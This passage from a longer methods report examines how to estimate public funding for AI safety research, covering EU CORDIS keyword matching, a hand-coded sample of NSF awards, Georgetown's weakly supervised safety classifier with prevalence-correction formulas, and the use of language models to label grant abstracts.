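where a and b are the depths of the two meanings in the tree and c is the depth of their closest shared ancestor. Warso and Baumgartner required at least 0.95. Two meanings at depth 10 with a shared parent at depth 9 score only 0.9, so the threshold mostly admits synonyms. But the program compares every meaning of each word, and "cloud" alone has 14, so it can match a meaning that the project's authors did not intend. Warso and Baumgartner removed "ecosystem" altogether because it refers to software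 in some projects and to wildlife in others.

They found that only 3.93% of the AI projects also fell under "Trust". They conclude that trustworthy AI is a main concern of few projects, although many funding calls mention it. The figure is some evidence for that, but it doesn't estimate the share of safety research. A project on the robustness of neural networks may have no keyword about trust, and one on whether patients trust a chatbot may have nothing to do with making the chatbot safer. As they acknowledge, the result also depends on how many terms each category contains, because a category with more terms is more likely to match.

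CORDIS covers research projects, but much of the EU's AI money goes elsewhere. Warso and Keseru (2026) examined the other sources in *From Frameworks to Factories* and found no consistent labelling of AI across them.

| Source | Label for AI |
|---|---|
| CORDIS (research projects) | EuroSciVoc fields |
| Financial Transparency System (EU payments) | A budget line named "Artificial Intelligence", in one programme only |
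| European Innovation Council's data hub (companies) | "AI, Data and ICT" |
| European Investment Fund's InvestEU equity list (investment funds) | "Artificial Intelligence", often among several tags for one fund |
| Funding and Tenders Portal (calls and projects) | None |
| Kohesio (regional development projects) | None |
| European Investment Bank's project list (loans) | None |

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended that the European Commission tag AI spending by the same criteria in every programme. The Commission refused, citing cost and burden, and the Council of the EU agreed with the Commission. Warso and Keseru conclude that nobody can effectively verify the headline figures for EU spending on AI. A total for AI safety would be even harder to verify, because it needs a second label that none of these sources has.

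### "Safety" and "trustworthy AI" in EU project texts

No subject label is narrower than AI, so the safety tag has to come from the project text, where "safety" and "security" often refer to food, transport or policing. Warso and Baumgartner found that AI projects took a larger share of the money in Horizon Europe's civil security and space programmes than in the one for digital technology and industry. Many of the AI projects are therefore in a programme where "security" usually means protection from crime, terrorism and disasters. Several European languages also use one word for both safety and security, such as "Sicherheit" in German, so the English terms may be used less consistently.

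Two EU projects show how false hits arise. EFRA, short for Extreme Food Risk Analytics, develops AI tools to help prevent food safety risks. A search for "AI" near "safety" is likely to flag it, although the project uses AI to reduce the danger from contaminated food. ALIGNER produced a roadmap for the use of AI by police. Its name matches "align*", a natural search term for AI alignment research, and its subject adds matches for "AI" and "security".

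Even "safe", "aligned" and "AI" in the same sentence may not indicate safety research in the narrow sense. *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026), an ERC news item on the health report, refers to making medical AI "safe, trustworthy and aligned with emerging EU rules", where "aligned" means compliant with the law. A keyword search could not distinguish a project abstract containing this phrase from one about aligning an AI system's goals with human intentions.

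Requiring the exact phrase "AI safety" would remove most of these false hits, but also many relevant projects. TAILOR, an EU research network on the "Foundations of Trustworthy AI", aims to reduce the risks of AI by combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation. Its description uses the EU's preferred term, "trustworthy AI", so the search would probably miss it. The phrase doesn't even appear in the title of ELSA, the "European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI".

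Adding "trustworthy AI" to the list would recover TAILOR, but the phrase also commonly describes EU AI policy in general. Warso and Keseru note that when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, she called it a partnership for "the development of trustworthy AI". Most of that money is for industry and computing infrastructure. Applicants have a reason to repeat the funder's language, so an abstract may contain the phrase even if the project does no work on trustworthiness.

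One compromise under the OECD's rule is to make "safe AI" and "AI safety" core terms and "trustworthy AI" a non-core term, alongside others such as "robustness", "verification" and "adversarial". EuroSciVoc labels can then help sort the results for hand coding, since a project with a food science label is more likely to be a false hit. Excluding projects automatically by label would be a mistake, because research on whether a self-driving car's neural network fails in fog may well have a transport label.

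## A hand-sorted sample of National Science Foundation awards

If no keyword reliably marks safety research, an analyst can use keywords only to find AI awards and have people read the results. Reading every AI award is slow, so the analyst reads a random sample and uses it to estimate the proportion of safety research among all AI awards. The most direct such estimate for NSF is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. It covers fiscal years 2018 to 2022, so all the awards predate the release of ChatGPT.

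The team wanted to know whether NSF's spending matched its statements. US strategy documents had listed trustworthy AI as a goal since 2016, but NSF had not published its spending on it. Programmes devoted to the subject, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, accounted for around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI. That figure leaves out safety research funded under general programmes, so the team looked at individual awards.

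### The search, the sample and the categories

The team searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, for nine terms, none of which refers to safety. The terms were "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning" and the abbreviations AI, ML, NLP and RL. The search returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year, many of them unrelated to AI. "ML", for instance, is also the name of a family of programming languages.

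The published list separates its nine search terms with commas rather than OR. A search that required all nine would have returned hardly any awards, so NSF's system at the time must have returned awards that matched any of them. Anyone who repeats the search in the rebuilt system should type OR between the terms.

Next, the team gave each award a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers in each year. It read the titles and abstracts of these 500 awards and sorted them into seven categories.

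| Category | What the team put in it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Work to make AI perform better, and general resources such as computing clusters |
| Applications | Existing AI methods applied to another field, such as climate science |
| Interpretability | Ways to understand how a model reaches its decisions |
| Robustness and safety | Reliability with unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and the study of possible failures |
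| Fairness | Ways to make models less biased |
| Privacy | Ways to train models without intruding on private data |
| Other | Awards not focused on AI |

The team gave every award a primary category, and some a second or third. It grouped interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy as "trustworthy AI", relying mostly on a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

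The broad search keeps recall high, and reading the results then improves precision. Suppose the directorate made 500 AI awards in a year, 60 of them (12%) for safety. A narrow search might return 400 awards, of which 380 concern AI but only 30 concern safety. The safety share would then be 30 of 380, or 8%, and careful reading can't reveal the error because the missing awards aren't on the list. A broad search might return 1,000 awards, including 490 of the AI awards and 59 of the safety awards. Once readers have marked the other 510 as "other", the share is 59 of 490, or 12%. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 awards would give the same answer on average with a tenth of the work.

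However, an analyst who reads a sample spends much of the time on irrelevant awards and ends up with a percentage instead of a full list. The sample contains only about a tenth of the safety projects NSF funded.

The Federation of American Scientists believed the search had found nearly all of the directorate's AI awards but reported no test of this. The nine search terms do not include "deep learning" or "neural network", so the search would have missed an abstract that used only those terms. The sample also excludes other directorates, including engineering, which funds research on control systems.

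The accuracy of the results depends partly on how many AI awards the sample contained. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports about 500 new AI projects across NSF in fiscal 2023. If earlier years were similar, no more than half of the 1,000 yearly hits were AI awards by NSF's count, and a sample of 100 contained at most about 50. The team may have used a looser definition of AI and kept more.

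### The estimated shares

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that 10 to 15% of the directorate's AI funds each year went to awards whose primary purpose fell into one of the four trustworthy AI categories. Robustness and safety was usually the largest category, at about 6%, while interpretability and fairness each received about 2%. Over the whole period, 18% of the funds went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI.

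How much of this is AI safety research depends on the definition. Robustness and interpretability together come to about 8%, and including fairness and privacy brings the share to the full 10 to 15%. Counting only research on controlling very capable systems would probably give much less than 6%, since the robustness category includes work such as stopping an image classifier from learning spurious patterns.

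The percentages also apply only to the computing directorate. If the same share held for all of the nearly $800 million, NSF would have spent $80 million to $120 million a year on trustworthy AI, four to six times the budget of the dedicated programmes. But other directorates probably fund more applications of AI and less research on AI itself, so these figures are likely to be too high. It would be better to apply the percentages to the computing directorate's own AI budget, which NSF lists in its annual budget requests.

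The study gives inconsistent figures for privacy research's share of funding in 2022, about 5% in its summary and over 6% in its detailed findings. Its figures for 2018, 0.1% and under 1%, are compatible, but 0.1% is an unreliable base for a growth rate. If the sample contained 50 AI awards averaging $500,000, 0.1% of the money would be $25,000, about the size of a workshop grant. If a single award accounted for that money and the random sample had missed it, the 2018 share would have been zero.

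The rise in privacy research is also hard to reconcile with the steady total. If privacy gained about five percentage points and the other three categories held their usual shares, the total should have risen from about 10% to 15% over the period, but the team saw no trend. Either the other categories shrank or random year-to-year variation was large enough to hide a rise of this size.

### Sampling error

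A 95% confidence interval shows how far a sample could plausibly be from the truth by chance. For a share p in a sample of n awards, the Wilson method, which NIST describes in its statistics handbook, gives the interval

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 12 of 100 awards concern safety, the interval runs from 7% to 20%. The table applies the formula to the reported shares, on the generous assumption that every award in the sample concerned AI and that all were the same size.

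| Category | Reported share | Interval for one year (100 awards) | Interval for five years (500 awards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four categories | about 12% | 7–20% | 9–15% |
| Robustness and safety | about 6% | 3–12% | 4–8% |
| Interpretability | about 2% | 0.6–7% | 1–4% |
| Fairness | about 2% | 0.6–7% | 1–4% |

Yearly samples of 100 awards are too small to distinguish a 10% share from a 15% share. Even if the true share never changed, two such samples would differ by five points or more over a quarter of the time. If the true share stayed at 12.5%, the highest and lowest of five yearly samples would typically differ by seven or eight points, so chance alone could explain the reported spread of about five points.

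This supports the team's decision not to claim a trend, but it doesn't show that funding was steady. The team could easily have missed a real increase from 10% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, they would have had to read about 400 of the 1,000 awards in each of the two years compared, even if all of them had concerned AI.

The Federation of American Scientists justified the sample size partly by saying it didn't expect massive shifts in the proportions if the sample grew from 10% of the hits to 20% or 30%. That is reasonable for the five-year average. For a single year, though, sampling 300 awards would have narrowed the interval around 12% from 7–20% to about 9–16%, which would help anyone interested in change over time.

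The true intervals are wider than those in the table because the team removed the non-AI awards before calculating the shares. If 50 of the 100 awards in a year concerned AI and six of those concerned safety, the share would still be 12%, but the interval would widen to 6–24%. A category with a 2% share would contain one award.

Weighting by money widens the interval again, because a few large awards can dominate the total. A common approximation replaces the number of awards with an effective sample size:

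n_eff = (sum of the amounts)² / (sum of the squared amounts)

If all the awards are worth the same amount, the effective sample size is the number of awards. If 45 of the 50 AI awards are worth $500,000 each and five are worth $2 million each, the effective sample size is about 34, and the interval around 12% becomes roughly 5–27%.

An analyst can reduce this problem without reading more abstracts. They can read all of the largest awards and sample only from the rest, so that chance no longer determines whether a very large award is included. They can also report the share of awards alongside the share of money, since one unusual grant affects the share of awards less.

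The privacy result is also less certain than it looks. If the shares in 2018 and 2022 correspond to one award in 100 and six in 100, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The team examined four categories, any of which could have shown a striking change by luck. However, the Federation of American Scientists places the increase around fiscal 2020, so a fairer test would compare all the awards before that year with all those after it. The cause of the increase is unknown.

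The five-year averages are more reliable. Even if only 250 of the 500 awards concerned AI, shares of 6% and 2% would mean about 15 awards on robustness and five on interpretability, a gap that chance would seldom produce. It is fairly safe to conclude that the directorate spent more on robustness than on interpretability in this period, and that trustworthy AI received far more than the 2.5% in dedicated programmes.

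### Primary or partial focus

Many awards have several purposes, and the estimate depends on how an analyst counts them. For example, a $900,000 project might aim to develop a model that performs better than existing ones and is also easier to interpret. The team would list capabilities as its primary category and interpretability as its second. The project would add nothing to the total for trustworthy AI if only primary purposes count, but the full $900,000 if a partial focus is enough. An analyst could also split the money, such as by assigning a third to the second purpose, but abstracts rarely contain the information to justify a particular split.

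Counting only primary purposes puts each dollar in one category, so the shares add up to 100%. It also keeps an award from being counted as safety research because of a passing mention of safety. But it forces coders to rank purposes that the researchers may have considered equally important. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that this ranking was often subjective. For example, when a project used a new AI method to solve a problem in another field, the coders had to decide whether the method or the problem was more central.

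Coders don't have to rank an award's purposes to count a partial focus, but they must notice every secondary purpose. The team added second and third categories only to awards that stood out as having several objectives. Checking every abstract for a secondary purpose might have turned up more, so the 18% is probably less reliable than the primary shares.

NSF's own safety programme had a stricter rule. It excluded proposals that improved safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance", as quoted in *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The better and more interpretable model counts towards the 18%, but this rule might have excluded it.

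A change in NSF policy would also affect counts under the two rules differently. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NSF consider asking every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. If applicants repeated the explanation in their abstracts, nearly every award could appear to have a partial focus, though the primary purposes might not change. The primary rule is therefore better for comparisons over time. For a single period, both figures are worth publishing, because the gap between them shows how much of the total consists of mixed projects.

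### Disagreement between coders

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not errors in the coding. Suppose 12 of every 100 AI awards concern safety. A coder who recognised 80% of them and wrongly added 3% of the other 88 would report a share of about 12%. If the coder wrongly added 6% instead, the reported share would be about 15%, which is a fifth higher because of fewer than three additional mistakes per 100 awards.

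The Federation of American Scientists gives no figure for agreement between coders and doesn't say how many people read each abstract. The coders also knew what the study was meant to measure, and the organisation used the results to argue for more funding of trustworthy AI. This may not have biased the labels, but a coder who expected to find safety research neglected might have been less likely to count a borderline award as safety research.

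The team argued that coders would agree more often on specific categories such as interpretability than on a simple choice between "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". This is plausible, because two readers are more likely to have the same idea of interpretability than of trustworthiness. Some disagreements between specific categories also don't change the total for trustworthy AI, such as when one coder chooses robustness and another chooses interpretability.

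The boundary between robustness and capabilities is harder to draw. A vision system that learns the right patterns instead of misleading ones is more robust but probably also more accurate, so a researcher could describe the same project either way. A written rule might settle such cases, where specific categories do little to help. For example, the rule could count an award as robustness only if the abstract names a failure that the project aims to prevent.

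The team wrote a clear rule for fairness. Many NSF abstracts describe efforts to include researchers from underrepresented groups, and the team ignored these efforts unless the project also aimed to reduce bias in models. A keyword search for "underrepresented" or "bias" could not make that distinction, so hand coding is more accurate in some cases, even if the coders disagree in others.

The team published its sorting of the sampled awards, which is the study's most useful safeguard. A second reader could code the same abstracts without looking at the original labels and calculate Cohen's kappa. At five minutes per abstract, all 500 would take about 42 hours. Other analysts can remove the categories they don't regard as safety research, or use the labels as a reference set for testing a keyword list. But if about 12% of the AI awards in the sample concern trustworthy AI, the reference set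 contains perhaps 30 to 60 positive examples, too few to measure recall precisely.

### Repeating the study for later years

Nobody appears to have repeated the study for awards after fiscal 2022. The closest later work measures AI in general. Bateyko and Levy searched notices of funding, not awards, and didn't estimate the share related to safety. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) used language models to help analyse 58,746 medical research projects and classified 15.9% of them as AI. The AI projects were 13% larger on average, so they received nearly 18% of the money.

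The old percentages are a poor guide to current spending because NSF's priorities have changed. In 2026, NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, published 15 research challenges in interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, which includes keeping meaningful human control over more capable future systems. The original categories would put AI control work under robustness and safety, where readers could not tell it apart from research on image classifiers. A repeat of the study should give AI control a separate category.

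The nine search terms also need revision. Following an executive order of September 2026, NSF is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications, according to its web page on AI, *Super Intelligence*. If researchers start using the term in their abstracts, searches with the old terms could miss new awards. Adding "super intelligence" and "deep learning" would create little extra work in a design where people already remove the false hits.

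A repeat may also have fewer awards to read. NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 11,380 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to figures cited by the Association of American Universities. If the number of hits in the computing directorate fell by the same proportion, there would be about 760 a year. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 63 hours. That would remove the sampling error and leave only the coding and the search to check.

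## Georgetown's trained classifier for AI safety research

Hand coding is practical for one part of NSF, but not for the millions of grants in Dimensions, which a trained classifier could label. The best-documented classifier for AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It tags research papers, and no published study appears to have run it, or any other trained AI safety classifier, on grants. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which tags AI safety research by other means, also covers papers. The nearest precedent on grants is a health economics classifier, described in *Analysis of the health economics portfolio*, that was trained on 234 NIH projects in that field and 3,898 other projects.

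ETO runs its safety classifier only on English-language papers that it has already tagged as AI. ETO's *AI safety* results page lists 11,829 papers with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 papers worldwide. Anyone can download the tags in ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, which covers an open index of publications. A paper not tagged as AI has a blank in the safety column instead of "false", because the safety classifier never ran on it.

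### The definition

No leading repository of papers has a single category for AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. The definition covers research that focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. A list of rules addresses common cases.

| Research topic | Usually counts? |
|---|---|
| Robustness to hostile or unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
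| Explainability | Yes |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Yes |
| Unwanted bias in AI systems or their data | Yes |
| Monitoring, control and testing of AI systems in use | Yes |
| Governance or user training that affects how a deployed system behaves | Yes |
| Most privacy-preserving machine learning | No |
| Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean | No |
| AI used against crime, cyber intrusion or other existing dangers | No |
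| Research agendas and studies of the safety field itself | No |

AI safety must be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment in a paper about something else is not enough. Work that only makes AI more accurate in general usually doesn't count either, and coders reject papers whose relevance is unclear. The rule about existing dangers would exclude EFRA, the EU project that uses AI to prevent food safety risks.

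Georgetown's privacy rule could determine whether a count of the same awards shows growth. Privacy was one of the four categories in the NSF sample that the Federation of American Scientists sorted, and its estimated share rose steeply between 2018 and 2022. If the four categories received 15% of the money in 2022, including 5% for privacy, Georgetown's rule would cut that year's total by about a third but hardly change the total for 2018.

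Georgetown's definition is narrower in some ways, but it also includes some work on governance and on AI systems that cooperate well with people, for which the NSF sample had no category. ETO has given privacy its own page, "AI + information privacy", according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Adding that page's total to the safety total would count any paper with both tags twice.

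Counting fairness research as safety can change the estimate even more. *Whose Safety?* classifies ethics and safety separately, and its first, deliberately inclusive stage placed 4.6% of 69,290 papers in safety and 7.5% in ethics. Counting all the ethics papers as safety research would raise the safety share to 12.1%. Georgetown's definition would include some of them, such as papers on methods for reducing bias, but not philosophical arguments about fairness.

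### Weak supervision

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one as safety research or not. Some of the papers came from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety research was likely to appear. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers and agreed with ETO's labels on 75% of them, according to ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, which documents the classifier.

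ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and used weak supervision, which trains a classifier on labels produced by many imperfect rules instead of by people. Each rule, or labelling function, marks a paper "safety" or "not safety", or leaves it unmarked. A program combines these results into one weak label per paper for training the classifier.

Suppose an abstract describes a vision system for self-driving cars. It mentions "adversarial" images and "distribution shift" (a difference between the training data and the conditions of use), and says the system achieves "state-of-the-art" results. Three rules, made up for this example, might vote as follows.

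| Rule | Vote | Correct when it votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "adversarial" | Safety | 80% |
| Contains "distribution shift" | Safety | 75% |
| Contains "state-of-the-art" | Not safety | 90% |

A simple majority would label the paper as safety research. A better method gives more weight to the more accurate rules. If the percentages come from a collection that is half safety research, and the rules make their mistakes independently, the votes correspond to odds of 4 to 1 for, 3 to 1 for and 9 to 1 against. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 4 × 3 / 9, or 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. But if only 30% of the papers concern safety, the starting odds are 3 to 7 and the probability falls to 36%, so the paper is probably not safety research.

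The program can estimate how accurate the rules are without any hand labels, by comparing how often they agree. Let c₁₂ be the share of papers on which rules 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and let a₁ be the accuracy of rule 1. If all three rules vote on every paper and make independent mistakes, then

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 65% of papers, rules 1 and 3 on 74%, and rules 2 and 3 on 70%. The values of c are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.40, so the right-hand side is 0.36 and a₁ is 80%. The method becomes unreliable when rules share their mistakes. For example, rules for "robust" and "robustness" would nearly always agree, so the program would estimate that both were accurate. Hand labels provide a check, and ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the papers it used for development.

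ETO ended up with 83 rules, of which 69 matched keywords, text patterns or dates in a paper's title, abstract, place of publication or year. The other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded papers a paper belonged to. At least one rule voted on 99% of the development papers, with an average of about five votes per paper, and rules contradicted each other on 10.5%.

The final classifier uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a paper's features into a probability:

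p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, such as how often a word appears, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The classifier can recognise some papers that match none of the keywords. For instance, if "perturbation" often appears alongside "adversarial" in the training papers, "perturbation" may get a positive weight too.

The keyword rules still shape the results because they produced most of the classifier's training labels. If no rule recognised formal verification as safety research, the classifier would probably learn to reject papers on it. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) warns that keyword queries can become outdated, and so can a classifier trained on keyword votes. If a rule based on publication year votes "not safety" on older papers, the classifier may miss early safety research and exaggerate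 the field's growth. ETO doesn't say how its date rules vote.

### What the scores measure

ETO reports a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 score of 76.3% on papers held back for validation. The F1 score is close to the 77% that Aiken and colleagues report for Georgetown's cybersecurity classifier. That classifier had the advantage of training on subject tags that authors and editors had given to papers.

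The validation set made up 15% of the data. If ETO divided its hand-labelled papers in the same proportion, it tested the classifier on about 420 of them. In that case, allowing only for sampling error, the true recall could be anywhere from 72% to 86%, and the true precision from 65% to 80%.

ETO doesn't state what share of the validation papers concerned safety, but the share can be calculated from its scores. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for safety and non-safety papers. The non-safety score must therefore be 88.7%, and all these figures are consistent only if about 31% of the papers were safety research.

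The 75% agreement between people makes the scores harder to interpret. If two coders each labeled 30% of papers as safety research and disagreed on 25%, they would both choose the same 17.5%, and each would choose another 12.5% that the other rejected. Measured against one coder's labels, the other's precision, recall and F1 would all be 17.5 / 30, or 58%. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.4.

By these measures the classifier agrees with the reference labels better than people agree with each other. Its scores imply that it matches about 85% of the labels. This doesn't make it a better judge of AI safety than a researcher. ETO developed the rules using its own staff's labels, while the second set of labels came from other CSET researchers. The classifier may have learned the ETO staff's habits, including ones their colleagues don't share, and would probably score lower against the colleagues'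 labels. Some of its apparent errors may also be papers that a second reader would label the same way the classifier did. Another classifier with an F1 of 80% on the same papers would not clearly be better. A fair comparison would need a reference set in which at least two people had read every paper and settled their disagreements.

### Applying the classifier where safety research is rarer

Suppose an analyst runs the classifier on 1,000 AI grants, 5% of which concern safety. For simplicity, assume that 30% of the test set was safety research and that the classifier has the same error rates on grants as on papers.

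| | Test set, 30% safety | Grants, 5% safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety records | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 239 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 88 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 327 | 160 |
| Precision | 73% | 25% |

In the test set, the classifier wrongly flags 88 of the 700 other records, a false-positive rate of 12.6%. The grants include 950 other records, so the same rate produces 120 false flags. The classifier therefore flags 16% of the grants, more than three times the true share, even though it recognises both kinds of record as well as it does in the test set.

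The earlier formula for correcting a count, T = F × P / R, would not help here if the analyst used the precision from the test set. It would give 160 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 147 safety grants instead of 50. The standard correction uses the false-positive rate instead, because that rate doesn't depend directly on how common safety research is. Let b be the true share of safety records, f the flagged share, R the recall and q the false-positive rate. The flagged records consist of correct flags and false ones:

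f = R × b + q × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (f − q) / (R − q)

For the grants, this is (0.160 − 0.126) / (0.798 − 0.126), or 5%. Like the earlier formula, it corrects the total without correcting which grants are on the list.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when a language model grades answers. They show that if the error rates are known, the formula's estimate stays unbiased when the base rate changes, whereas methods that carry over the precision become biased. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same formula.

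### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new collection, and Georgetown's own results show that they may not. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the classifier tags only about 2% of AI papers as safety research. With a false-positive rate of 12.6%, the corrected share would be (0.02 − 0.126) / 0.672, or −16%, which is impossible. The false-positive rate among all AI papers could be at most about 2%, even if every tag were wrong.

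The likely explanation is that the hand-labelled papers were unusually hard to classify. Many came from places that publish safety research, so even the papers that didn't qualify probably resembled those that did. Most AI papers are much easier to reject. The same may be true of most AI grants, in which case the classifier would flag far fewer than 16% of them. But nobody has measured its false-positive rate on grants, and small errors in that rate have large effects on the estimated share of safety grants. The table shows these effects when the true share is 5% and the analyst always assumes a false-positive rate of 12.6%.

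| Actual false-positive rate on grants | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.6% | −1.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| 12.6% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 18.2% | 8.4% |

An error in recall matters less when the topic is rare. If recall on grants were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected share would fall only to 3.5%.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong even more easily. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the use of error rates measured on one AI model's answers to correct another model's scores. In simulations with a weak grader, the correction made the comparison worse when the two models' error rates differed enough. In a real test on biology questions, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. An analyst who used one set of error rates to compare NSF with Horizon Europe would run the same risk, because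 the classifier may wrongly flag the two funders' abstracts at different rates.

Researchers don't always check this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. It assumed that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews also held for pairs written by people, which it called plausible but untested. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests a partial check. If only the base rate has changed, different classifiers should produce the same corrected share, so a large gap between their results suggests the assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two classifiers trained on papers could make the same mistakes on grants. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) provides a formal statistical test.

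Even if the error rates do carry over, the analyst knows them only approximately. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − b)² × q(1 − q)/m₀ + b² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − q)²

where n is the number of records in the new collection, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-safety and safety records in the reference set. With 10,000 grants and a reference set of 420 records, of which 126 are safety research, the 95% interval around 5% runs from about zero to more than 10%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

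For a topic this rare, it is more efficient to estimate the share directly from a random sample of hand-coded grants than to use the sample to measure the classifier's error rates. The formula implies that the second approach would need about five times as many hand-coded grants to get an equally narrow interval. Fiedler favours PPI++, which starts from the share in a hand-coded sample and adjusts it using the difference between the classifier's results on the sample and on the full collection. At the error rates assumed here, PPI++ would improve the estimate about as much as hand-coding 20% more grants.

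The classifier is more useful for finding individual safety grants. In the example, a person without the classifier would have to read all 1,000 grants to find the 50 safety grants, or 20 for each one found. With it, they could read the 160 flagged grants and find 40, or four for each one found, but they would miss the other ten.

### Award abstracts and paper abstracts

Grants and papers differ in ways that could change both error rates. A paper's abstract reports what researchers did and found. Researchers usually write an award abstract before most of the work has begun, and use it to promise results and explain the public benefits. An award for faster route planning might say that the research will lead to safer roads. Georgetown's definition would exclude this award because safety is not its main subject, but a classifier trained on papers has had few examples from which to learn to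 ignore such statements.

Award abstracts also lack some of the signs that help identify ordinary AI research. ETO treats an emphasis on better benchmark scores as evidence against a safety label, but researchers starting a project have no new scores to report. Grants also have no journal or conference, which some of ETO's rules used. Recall could also fall, because one award may cover several years and aims. If only one of four planned studies concerns robustness, words about the other three will dominate the abstract, even though the robustness study may later produce a paper that is plainly about safety.

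There is some evidence of such differences in health research. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier for project descriptions and another for the resulting papers. They classed fewer than 5% of projects in the health programme of Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, as basic biomedical research, yet such research remained a central part of the published work. Applicants may have emphasised the practical goals that the funder wanted and then published the laboratory research needed to reach them.

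Some of the gap may also come from the classifiers. The project classifier labelled 80% of its training examples correctly in cross-validation, compared with about 95% for the paper classifier. However, the paper classifier had twice as many examples, chosen because they clearly belonged to one category, so the scores don't prove that grants are harder to classify.

Dimensions has had trouble going the other way, from grants to papers. Herzog and Lunn (2018) acknowledge in *Response to the letter ‘Field classification of publications in Dimensions’* that its field classifier, when trained only on Australian grants, placed none of 201 papers by Lutz Bornmann, who studies research evaluation, in the closest available field. After Digital Science improved the training examples for that field, a test version placed more than 45% of the papers there. The change from grants to papers was probably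 not the only cause, since the original training set also covered some fields poorly.

Award abstracts need some cleaning before classification. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) studied 8,715 NSF education awards, first removing standard administrative text from the abstracts. It then excluded 73 awards (under 1%) because 41 had no abstract, 19 had fewer than 40 useful words and 13 had only administrative descriptions. Standard text left in thousands of abstracts could be a bigger problem than the unusable records, because a classifier trained on papers may treat it as evidence about the research.

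Instead of applying the classifier to grants, an analyst could look up the papers each award produced and use ETO's tags for those. This would work poorly for recent awards, which have few papers or none, and could give a different picture of a funder's priorities, as it did in health research.

The other option is to train a classifier on grants. The health economics example suggests that a few hundred positive examples may be enough, although that classifier also used the specific aims and research plans in NIH's confidential applications. If 5% of AI grants concern safety, an analyst would have to read about 4,700 randomly chosen grants to find 234 examples. Reading only the grants that Georgetown's classifier flags, at a precision of 25%, would reduce this to about 940. But most of those examples would be of kinds the classifier already recognises, so the analyst should also read some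 unflagged grants to find the kinds it misses.

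## Language models that read every abstract

Training a classifier on grants takes hundreds of labelled examples, which are slow to collect when safety awards are rare. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can label abstracts from a written definition alone. Researchers have used such models to tag AI safety papers and to sort grants on other subjects, but no published study appears to have used one to pick out AI safety grants.

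### From a definition to a label

The analyst writes a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each title and abstract. The prompt defines the categories, gives rules for borderline cases and specifies the answer format. A program then submits the records one by one and saves the answers in a table.

*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to sort NSF education awards into theoretical, practical and balanced projects. The model had to fill in four fields for each award. The paper includes the full prompt.

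| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Theoretical, practical, balanced or unclear |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Rationale | One sentence explaining the label |
| Evidence | A short phrase from the proposal |

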